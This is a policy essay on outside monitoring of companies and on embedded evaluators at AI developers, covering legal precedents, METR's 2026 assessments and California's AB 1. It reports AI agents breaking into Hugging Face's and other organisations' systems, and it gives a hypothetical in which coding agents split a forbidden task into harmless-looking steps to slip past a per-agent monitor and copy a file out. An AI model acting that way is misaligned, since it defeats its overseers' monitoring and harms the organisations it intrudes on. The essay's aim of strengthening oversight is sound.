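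There are decent reasons to keep such a report confidential. A list of the holes in a bank's money-laundering checks or an AI developer's safeguards would help people get around them. Employees may also speak more freely to someone who will not publish what they say. But secrecy can hide undue leniency, as in bank supervision, and here it can also hide the fact that prosecutors ignored a damning report.

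Two years earlier, in the Apple case, the same appeals court had ordered the release of Bromwich's fee terms because he was an arm of the court. Public access to a document thus depended on whether the monitor answered to a judge or to a prosecutor, which is an odd basis for the decision. A statute could instead require a public version of every report, with a statement on the redactions like the one the Hugging Face investigators attached.

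### Facebook

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, accused Facebook of misleading users about their privacy. Facebook agreed to settle in 2011 without admitting it had broken the law. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outsider assess it after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and hired the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), subject to an FTC official's approval.

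PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million users, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that got a redacted copy of the report under freedom-of-information law. Facebook already knew that a data-mining firm had improperly obtained users' data, but it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC.

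The Daily Herald reported that PwC had to check whether Facebook was complying with the settlement, not with privacy law in general, and that PwC may never have had access to Facebook's algorithms or source code. PwC's earlier reports were just as favourable, and none named an individual author.

PwC may not have wanted to upset its client, a problem that also arises with private audits of AI. But the 2012 order was also badly designed. Each assessment had to explain why Facebook's controls were adequate and "certify" that they worked, which in effect left PwC no way to report that they didn't. After the first report, Facebook had to give the FTC an assessment only if the FTC asked for it.

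PwC did criticise Facebook in 2019, a year after the scandal became public. Its audit found, among other things, that the company had mismanaged employees' privacy training, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. That same year the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook, alleging that it had used deceptive settings and had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules (FTC, 2019). The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) then redefined the assessor's job.

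| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook, with approval from the FTC and a committee of independent directors |
| Removal | No specific rule | Only with a majority vote of that committee |
| Content of the report | Explains why the controls are adequate and certifies that they work | Assesses each part of the programme and identifies gaps and weaknesses |
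| Evidence | Accepted professional standards | Specific evidence, and no finding that relies primarily on management's word |
| Facebook's duty to the assessor | Not stated | Disclose all material facts and provide all relevant, non-privileged material |
| Delivery to the FTC | First report only, then on request | Every report, within ten days of completion |

The assessor also meets the independent directors every quarter, partly without managers present, and may not withhold documents from the FTC by citing trade secrets. Facebook must tell the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside app has obtained the data of 500 or more users in breach of Facebook's rules, a requirement that would have covered Cambridge Analytica.

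On paper, these changes deal with most of what went wrong. But Facebook still picks the assessor, and someone inside the company still has to recognise that a fact is material and pass it on. Two of the FTC's commissioners dissented from the new order. Changing it again may not be simple. The timeline in the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) includes a November 2024 decision on whether the Commission has the authority to modify such orders.

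Facebook, now called Meta, has since become a major AI developer, and the assessments are due to continue until 2040. The privacy programme covers any product that uses people's personal information and has special rules for facial recognition. So a company that a targeted AI mandate would cover already has an outside assessor. The assessor can examine the company's AI products for privacy problems, but has no mandate to ask whether a model could escape from a test environment.

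### Why the legal basis does not stretch

None of these three cases gives the government a general power to monitor companies. Judge Cote could impose a monitor on Apple because she had found a violation, and the Second Circuit kept his work close to the remedy she had ordered. HSBC and Facebook were bound by agreements they had signed to avoid a worse outcome. Neither basis for monitoring applies to a developer that has done nothing wrong.

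HSBC arguably had little choice about accepting a monitor, so the law already tolerates forced access, but only to companies that the government could otherwise have taken to court. Even then, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors may not use a monitor as a punishment and should limit the monitor's work to the problem that made one necessary. To put monitors inside law-abiding companies, a legislature has to pass a statute, as Congress did for national banks, and that statute has to respect the constitutional limits on inspections without suspicion.

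A monitor imposed only after an offence could also come too late to prevent a catastrophe. A legislature could still impose one as the penalty for a smaller breach, such as hiding an incident or filing a false safety report. That would be much easier to defend in court than a universal mandate, and it would send scarce evaluators to companies that had given some reason for distrust.

### The Justice Department's change of policy

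Federal prosecutors have lately become much less keen on monitors. In April 2025 Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* (2025) reported that the department had paused existing monitorships for a review. A month later the head of its Criminal Division issued new rules. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, tells prosecutors to consider four things before they impose a monitor:

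- the risk of further crimes that significantly affect US interests;
- whether another regulator can do the job;
- the quality of the company's compliance programme and culture;
- the company's ability to test its own controls.

If prosecutors still want a monitor, they must cap the hourly rate, approve a cost estimate for each phase and meet the monitor and the company together at least twice a year. The company nominates three to five candidates and names its first choice. It must also promise not to employ the monitor for two years after the monitorship ends.

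Apple would have welcomed most of this in 2013. The concern about cost is reasonable. Bloomberg Law found that Glencore paid $142 million for two monitors over 2023 and 2024. But a prosecutor who approves the budget phase by phase can also underfund an inconvenient inquiry. For an AI developer, the question about other regulators would favour a monitor, because no federal agency examines AI developers the way the Federal Reserve examines banks.

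Gibson Dunn found that the Justice Department's Criminal Division imposed no monitors in 2025. The department also ended Glencore's monitorships ahead of schedule that March, and that of NatWest Markets, a British bank's trading arm, in September. PYMNTS's *Binance and Justice Department in Talks to End Oversight Requirement* includes the shipbuilder Austal USA among the companies whose monitorships ended early.

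Prosecutors accused Boeing of concealing software failures from the aviation regulator, but the company got an "independent compliance consultant" instead of a monitor. Boeing helps write the consultant's work plan and can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason, and the agreement does not define what the consultant may see. Prosecutors in New Hampshire, who do not have to follow the Criminal Division's rules, were stricter with Old Dutch Mustard, a food company, in a water-pollution case. Its consultant has a five-year term, full access to records and staff, and the power to make binding recommendations.

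The cryptocurrency exchange Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to failures in its controls on money laundering and sanctions. It paid $4.3 billion and accepted two monitors, one reporting to the Justice Department and the other to the Treasury. They began work in 2024. By September 2025 the company was in talks to end the Justice Department's monitorship early.

In early 2026 several news outlets reported that Binance had fired internal investigators who had warned executives about more than $1 billion flowing to wallets linked to Iran. Binance denies that the dismissals were related to the warnings. FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Bloomberg report, says that by October the Justice Department was reviewing whether the company had complied with its settlement but had not charged anyone.

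The monitors may have told the government all about it, but they made no public comment. According to *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors* (Weiss, 2026), neither the monitors nor the two agencies immediately answered Weiss's questions. Blumenthal (2026), a senator whose subcommittee was investigating Binance, had to write to the acting attorney general to ask about the monitorship's status.

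## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work in their offices, although no court, prosecutor or regulator required it. METR worked at both companies, and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, joined it at OpenAI. These were the first embedded assessments of AI developers' internal systems, and both companies have since promised more. But the companies set or negotiated every term, so the two visits also show what a law requiring access would have to change.

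### Three weeks at Anthropic

The first assessment, METR's three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring, began when an Anthropic employee approached METR. The single evaluator could test the live system, not just a copy. METR reported in late March that it had found several weaknesses Anthropic did not know about, and the company fixed one within 24 hours.

The limits seem to have come more from the agreed scope than from refusals. The exercise covered only some of the monitoring, and Charnock and colleagues found no mention of what staff do after a monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI's June alert later showed that this gap is significant.

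METR gave Anthropic its findings before publication, and the public version contains redactions. Some findings came out only in May, in METR's wider report on four companies. METR described no procedure for cases where Anthropic declined to fix something, and it and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a return visit.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to the second assessment on 29 July 2026, eight days after it told the public about the Hugging Face break-in. The agreement listed seven questions, six of them about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed.

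The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation, its plans to fix the problem, and agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The evaluators could therefore explain what the agents had done, but could say little about how well OpenAI had responded.

Within that scope, Wijk and colleagues worked with 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the evaluators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. A less cooperative company could have held them to the original two days.

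The evaluators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The evaluators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they had to ask for data and rely on OpenAI to extract it.

Wijk and colleagues also had far more text than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The same model had taken part in the incident, and although they noticed no lies in its analysis, they could not rule them out. A competitor's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let the competitor process its transcripts.

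OpenAI used its broad redaction rights. The evaluators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the evaluators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on a draft. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit they worried while drafting about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

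OpenAI later extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused the company of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asked whether it had restricted METR and Redwood's access to information. The two organisations then returned for a different project, in which one employee from each spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR reported in October that they too had found new vulnerabilities.

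Goyal, Cen and Ho write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that no other outsiders investigated the incident. They add that it did not trigger California's reporting duty, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident too narrowly to include it.

### What the public gets to read

METR had a little more control over publication when it assessed four companies in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided what non-public information METR could release, but none had the right to approve the public report as a whole. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required a company's approval.

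But until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR also admits that it challenged redactions only when they seemed important, left out some unflattering claims that it considered weak or marginal, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explains that it depends on good working relationships with them, which is a good argument for giving evaluators a right of access that does not depend on the companies' goodwill.

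The disagreement about publication sharpened in the autumn, when METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report. In October METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low as of July. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version had led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* followed in November. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

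Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the problem worse. But readers then have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing all the evidence. A law could reduce this reliance on METR by requiring that a regulator receive the full report. The public would still see only part of the evidence, but someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator could check the rest.

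### Seven choices

Charnock and colleagues used the two visits and inspections in other industries to work out what a host and an evaluator need to agree on before an evaluation starts.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| Information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees doing similar work |
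| Duration | Fixed, flexible, continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, periodic, after set events, unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes, on top of the continuous work |
| Terms | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Settle all four in advance |
| Disclosure | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
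| Escalation | None, a senior employee, the board, government | A named senior employee, then the board; government in later versions |

Recent accidents have exposed failures in all three subjects, but some subjects are harder to assess than others. METR has shown that an outsider can test agent monitoring in a few weeks. Checking a model's alignment throughout its development could require looking at unfinished versions and training methods, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. It would also require people as skilled as the developer's own senior researchers.

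Evaluators need all three kinds of information because each can expose errors in the others. A policy may describe a review that staff say they usually skip, and a test of the system may show that both accounts are wrong. Under the recommendations, a developer that refuses a request has to give the evaluator a specific reason. That makes refusals easier to report, although nobody can overrule them.

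Some audits need less access than this. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out audits, and varied each network's size, number of queries and access to the audited model's internals. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access when the task was to measure a gap in how a model treated two groups, but access to internals was decisive when the task was to detect a developer reporting a false answer. The first result suggests that a developer could sometimes offer data in place of deeper access. But both tests used small models that the researchers had built themselves, and the study did not cover logs, staff interviews or live safeguards, which are the main reasons for sending evaluators on site.

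Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence because a developer's internal systems change often. A resident evaluator can check whether a repair still works a month later, and can start investigating an incident without negotiating a new contract. The main danger is that the evaluator becomes too familiar with the developer, as bank examiners can with banks. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator's coworkers who are not based at the developer review the findings from time to time.

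Surprise visits are common in food, drug and nuclear inspection, but they would be awkward at an AI company, which may need time to vet visitors and arrange supervised access. An evaluator who already has a pass and a laptop can check something without notice because those steps aren't needed.

The legal terms should include a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and should preserve any right to report wrongdoing to the authorities. Escalation is the least developed part of the scheme. Charnock and colleagues do not settle which findings are serious enough to go to the board. The board would also have to be independent and willing to act, and even Silicon Valley Bank's examiners, who had much stronger powers, hesitated.

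### Working safeguards

Developers worry that evaluators will see valuable secrets, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues answer with precautions that other industries already use:

- In patent cases, experts read source code on the owner's secured computers. They may not take copies, and someone logs each inspection.
- European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank and can read its systems but not change them.
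- Visitors to US facilities for highly classified material hand over their electronic devices, and cleared staff escort anyone without clearance.
- Health researchers use secure environments in which staff check any material before it leaves.

An AI company could combine these measures by issuing its own laptops, keeping evaluators away from unrelated teams, logging what they open and storing their notes on its premises. Evaluators could also agree not to join a competitor for a time. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators might then pose a smaller risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

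Working on site can also be safer than working remotely, because the developer does not have to send credentials or model data to an outside network. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The same precautions can weaken an evaluation. An escort can hear what employees tell the evaluator, and a company that stores the evaluator's notes may be able to read them. A law would need to let the host protect its secrets without letting it supervise the inquiry. For example, a third party could hold the notes.

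Confidentiality also has legal limits. Charnock and colleagues note that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An AI developer might likewise fear that a candid evaluation will end up as evidence against it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should warn the developer of any legal demand for the evaluation and ask the court for confidential treatment, but accept that some legal risk will remain.

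### Promises and payments

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised a review team desks, company laptops, continuing access and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators access like that of employees. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

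Amodei's rule on redactions is much narrower than the one OpenAI used in August. But it still allows Anthropic to withhold commercially sensitive evidence, which could cover almost anything about how fast its research is going.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to a summary by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and accept no payment that depends on the result.

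Anthropic's next step fits these conditions poorly. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic said that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. By comparison, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

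Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damning report could hurt both its client and its own sales. Facebook's long arrangement with PwC is a discouraging precedent. However, evaluators are scarce, and a large consulting firm can train many more than a non-profit can.

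METR returned to Anthropic within a month, this time with a team. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) confirmed that the company had begun to give the team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to "partner with" independent auditors or evaluators, wording loose enough to cover a few days of testing through an interface.

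### What an invitation cannot secure

An evaluator who needs an invitation cannot enter a company that does not want outside evaluators. Anthropic has disclosed three cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and NPR reported a similar case at Meta in August. In each case, the company could decide whether to invite outsiders to investigate.

An invitation also can't guarantee that the evaluators will stay. Amodei has promised continuing access, but a new chief executive or a bad quarter could change that. A contract would help until it expired. Withdrawing access publicly would be embarrassing, especially if competitors still had evaluators on site, and that may be enough to make some companies keep their promises. METR's silent exit option removed this pressure. A national bank, by contrast, has to admit examiners for as long as it remains a national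 bank.

Voluntary access also puts cooperative companies at a disadvantage. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that admits evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that other developers avoid. It may have to publish an embarrassing fault while a competitor with the same fault says nothing. xAI was not among the four companies in METR's pilot, so the public has no comparable assessment of it. A law could require every frontier developer to admit evaluators.

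Compelling access would also risk losing the cooperation that companies give voluntarily. OpenAI gave its evaluators more time and data than it had agreed to, while Apple fought its court-appointed monitor over the wording of the order. A reluctant AI company could supply only what a statute lists, so the law would have to give evaluators a general right to relevant information and a quick way to settle disputes.

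### Leicht's permanent presence

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the US government to secure this access for independent evaluators. A few of them would always be inside each leading AI company. They would read its internal messages and logs, talk to executives and eat in the cafeteria. They would also investigate incidents, assess safety practices and be able to contact officials directly if something looked dangerous.

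Leicht prefers independent organisations to government inspectors partly because the government lacks the expertise and several departments are competing to run AI policy, so a team built in one department could lose its role if another won. He also thinks that staff would be more guarded with officials, and that placing officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. His evaluators could not give companies orders, only inform the government, which would decide separately whether to act.

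Leicht would rather have a statute but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. As a stopgap, the White House would tell companies what it wanted, by telephone if necessary. He admits that governing this way is objectionable and "not precisely constitutional", but expects companies to comply because they do not want a fight with the administration. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic in particular would not risk their stock market listings. Anthropic completed its listing in November, so that argument no longer applies to it in the same way.

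Telephone calls might well get evaluators into companies faster than a bill would, but they would not give evaluators a right to be there. A company could not know the limits of what officials might demand, and an administration that lost interest could let the arrangement lapse without telling the public.

Leicht expects evaluators to become tougher once companies can no longer choose whether to host them. That seems right insofar as evaluators hold back for fear of losing money or invitations. But the New York Fed's examiners had a legal right to be inside the banks and still learned to defer to them. Leicht accepts that social pressure will remain, and suggests rotating evaluators, supporting more organisations that can do the work, and having the government oversee them. That oversight would still require some government expertise.

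### Whole-Lab Inspection

An even more intrusive proposal would send American inspectors into Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors into American ones. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, calls this "Whole-Lab Inspection". The inspections are meant to let each country check that the other is keeping to an agreement to slow AI development.

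The inspectors would have broad physical access to companies and data centres. They could also read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records, so the scheme would need no new technology. Inspectors could examine the largest computing jobs for forbidden research. To find secret projects, the two governments would compare chip makers' sales records with the computing power companies had declared, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check.

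The obvious objection is that each country would hand its trade secrets to its main rival. The commentary replies that inspection would make little difference because those secrets already leak through employees who change jobs, published research, spies and hackers. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a thief usually gets fragments and risks exposure, while an inspector could legally read a company's research as it happened. The commentary also compares the scheme to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads, but counting a warhead does not require anyone to reveal how it works. International nuclear inspectors are also restricted to agreed points within declared sites.

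If either country pulled out of the agreement, both would keep the secrets their inspectors had learned. Until then, those secrets would plausibly be worth less, because inspectors could stop either side from using them in research forbidden during the slowdown. The US government would also need legal authority to make American companies admit Chinese officials, and the commentary treats this as a matter of political will.

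## California's bill for state-assigned evaluators

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on the first day of California's new legislative session. The bill would have the state assign evaluators to the largest AI developers instead of letting them choose their own, and state officials could order a developer to suspend a model. It would amend SB 53, the 2025 reporting law. Both houses of the legislature still have to pass the bill, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, would then decide whether to sign it.

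### From SB 53 to AB 1

California came close to requiring third-party audits in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would also have made frontier developers assess their models' risks and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to a California Assembly committee, he accepted that the risks were real but stressed how hard it is to make policy with so little evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts he had convened, set out the "trust but verify" approach that became SB 53.

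SB 53 mainly requires developers to produce documents. A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also send confidential summaries of risk to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. But the California Assembly's 2025 analysis of the bill pointed out that it sets no particular standard. A developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

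The accidents of summer 2026 exposed a second weakness. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can also count, but not during an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody, and they did so during a test of hacking skill, which may or may not fit the exception. Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold, though Goyal and colleagues had concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not.

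Newsom responded in September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to study four changes to the law:

- placing independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state licenses to check AI developers against set standards, on site at every large frontier developer;
- having such bodies verify the developers' frameworks and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
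- widening the definition of a reportable incident.

LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) said the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The order put no new duty on any company.

The officials' report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommended giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

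*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, had appeared eight days earlier and recommended a more gradual approach. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues called the law a critical first step that would produce evidence for later rules. They wanted California to strengthen its supply of evaluators, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and respond to the prospect of recursive self-improvement. AB 1 is much closer to the officials' report. *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the bill, summarizes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, "actual enforcement", and recursive self-improvement added as a catastrophic risk.

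| | SB 53 (2025) | AB 1 (as introduced) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
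| Internal AI use | Large developers periodically send OES a summary of their risk assessments | Developers must assess catastrophic risk before internal use |
| Outside monitor | None required | State-assigned embedded evaluators at large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | OES may suspend a model's training, use or release |

### Which developers the bill covers

The new computing threshold is a tenth of the old one. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about twice the new threshold to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The threshold is therefore low for a law about the frontier, and more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper. Even so, AB 1 leaves out most of the AI companies for which the November report recommended standards. A company that crosses the threshold without spending heavily on research would have the lighter duties, such as reporting incidents,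 but would not have to host an evaluator.

Research spending is a better test than revenue for deciding which companies must host evaluators. A start-up can raise billions and train a dangerous model before it has anything to sell, and under SB 53 it would not count as a large developer. Spending also tracks internal AI use more closely than sales do. But private companies seldom publish their research budgets, and a company like Google would have to separate frontier research from its engineers' other work. To apply the test, California would need to see companies' accounts or at least require a sworn figure.

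### The evaluators' terms

Bauer-Kahan's public summary describes the bill's central provision as "state-assigned embedded evaluators". A section of the bill covers the logistics, and the earlier cases suggest what legislators should look for in it.

State assignment removes the most obvious fault in Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, because a developer could not hire a friendly evaluator or dismiss a tough one. California would still have to decide who employs the evaluators. It could use civil servants or assign a private organisation from an approved list, which is closer to what Newsom intended in his order. If it chose a private organisation, it would have to stop that organisation from selling the developer other services during the assignment and for some years afterwards.

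The state has few experts to draw on, as the later careers of the Carnegie study's contributors show. One of its writers has moved to OES, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Licensing will also take time. Newsom's order gives officials until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria for verification organisations to apply. If AB 1 relied on those organisations, the state would have nobody to assign before then.

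The evaluators' access has to match the developer's duties. To check a risk assessment that a developer made before using a model internally, evaluators would need to see unreleased models and logs of what agents did, and to talk with the staff who run them.

Newsom's order described organisations that would be on site but would conduct "periodic audits and evaluations". That is less than the continuous presence Charnock and colleagues recommend, and a developer could train a model and start using it between audits.

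Paying for the evaluators should be legally simple. California's constitution treats many state charges as taxes, which need a two-thirds vote in the legislature, but it exempts charges that cover the reasonable cost of inspections and audits. The state could bill the large developers and pay the evaluators itself, much as the Comptroller of the Currency does with banks.

SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the state's public records law. The evaluators' findings could stay secret in the same way unless AB 1 requires a public version.

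A developer might also refuse to cooperate. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to seek civil penalties in court, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company that spends at least $100 million a year on research might rather pay one such fine than admit an evaluator at an awkward moment. A penalty for each day of refusal would work better, as would barring a developer from starting to use a new model internally while it is keeping its evaluator out.

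### Assessments, reports and orders

The evaluator would work alongside several other powers, some of which, such as faster reporting, would achieve little alone. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in two days after noticing suspicious activity. If the 24-hour deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, as SB 53's 15-day deadline does, California would have heard only about a day before everyone else. Far more time passed before the company noticed, and an evaluator might have shortened that delay, but faster reporting would not have.

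The one-hour rule covers a different case, such as when an agent is still active inside a hospital's network. An hour doesn't leave time for a careful account, but emergency staff only need a telephone call at that point.

The duty to assess a model before internal use fills the largest gap in SB 53. But internal models have no release date, so the bill has to define when internal use begins. Engineers test partly trained versions for weeks, and some of those tests involve real work on the company's code. A developer could not gather the evidence it needs for the assessment if every test counted as internal use. But if only company-wide use counted, a small research team could give an unassessed model broad permissions. A sensible trigger would depend on what the model can access, such as the company's private code or training systems.

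Emergency orders are the strongest power in the bill. Newsweek reported that OES could suspend a model's training, use or release. OES could also order a developer to disclose information about an incident, which will often be the more useful first step. No order can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, because anyone may have a copy. OES is used to fires and earthquakes, where the emergency is obvious, and has little experience judging software. The bill's planned California Frontier AI Preparedness Center might supply some of the missing expertise.

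The bill would also strengthen whistleblower protection. SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer outside that group may know that a safeguard does not work, and an evaluator needs such people to speak freely.

### A disputed finding

Suppose a large developer has thousands of coding agents running on an unreleased model. The state's evaluator discovers that the monitoring system reviews each agent separately, so a group can divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps without raising an alarm. In her test, a group copies a dummy file out of a restricted network. The developer accepts the result but disputes its importance. It argues that other controls protect anything valuable, and that stopping the agents to repair the monitoring system would delay its research by two months.

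Under SB 53 there would be no evaluator, and the state would probably never learn of the problem. Even if the developer's own staff found it, the company would have no incident to report because nothing had gone wrong yet. The company might mention the weakness in its next summary to OES, but it would choose how to describe it.

Under AB 1, the evaluator can also compare her result with the risk assessment the developer had to complete before using the model. If that assessment rated the risk as low because the monitoring would catch groups of agents, it was wrong, and she can show why. The dispute is then about a specific claim in a legally required document, which an official can judge much more easily than a general disagreement about danger. She should send OES her evidence together with the developer's reply.

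She also needs to search the logs. If agents have already used the gap on real systems, the developer may have to report an incident within 24 hours. If they haven't, the legal position is less certain. Bauer-Kahan's summary describes emergency orders as a way to contain a critical safety incident or obtain information about one, but she told Newsweek that the state would be able to shut models down "if the risks are too high". The developer would insist on the narrower reading, because a gap that no agent has exploited is a risk and not an incident. Perhaps the most important point for the bill to clarify is whether OES can act before any harm occurs.

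If OES can act, it could order the developer to cut the agents' access to the restricted network for a week while a second evaluator repeats the test. A full shutdown would be hard to justify on one disputed test, but doing nothing would repeat the mistake at Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners waited until they were sure. If the second test doesn't reproduce the result, the developer has lost a week of access. If it does, OES can set a deadline for the repair and keep the restriction until the evaluator has checked it.

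The developer could ask a court to block the order, but American courts let governments act before holding a hearing when delay would be dangerous. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city inspectors to seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten, because the owner could sue later if they were wrong. A judge would more readily apply that precedent to a one-week restriction than to an open-ended ban on a model that earns billions.

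### Supporters and critics

The bill starts with powerful support. Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, is a co-author, and Attorney General Rob Bonta's department is a sponsor, which Mowshowitz notes it does only a handful of times a year. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that the incoming governor had promised to move quickly. Several OpenAI employees have praised the bill, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it urgent and said he hoped Google would support it. They were speaking for themselves, not for their employers, which would have to accept the evaluators.

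Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, assuming that legislators will fix its "technical issues". To critics who say that such laws protect the leading developers from competition, he replies that the laws put those developers at a disadvantage, because the meaningful restrictions fall only on them. He is right about small companies, but less clearly right about a developer that spends $150 million a year on research and has to host evaluators on the same terms as one that spends many billions.

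Developers are likely to object most to the emergency orders. Moses (2026) observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that AI companies tend to oppose any government power to shut down their models, though he expects some version to pass. The companies have a decent argument, because an official who wrongly stops a model can cut off thousands of businesses that depend on it, and OES would decide with much less knowledge than the company has. This is a reason to keep the orders short and have a court review them quickly.

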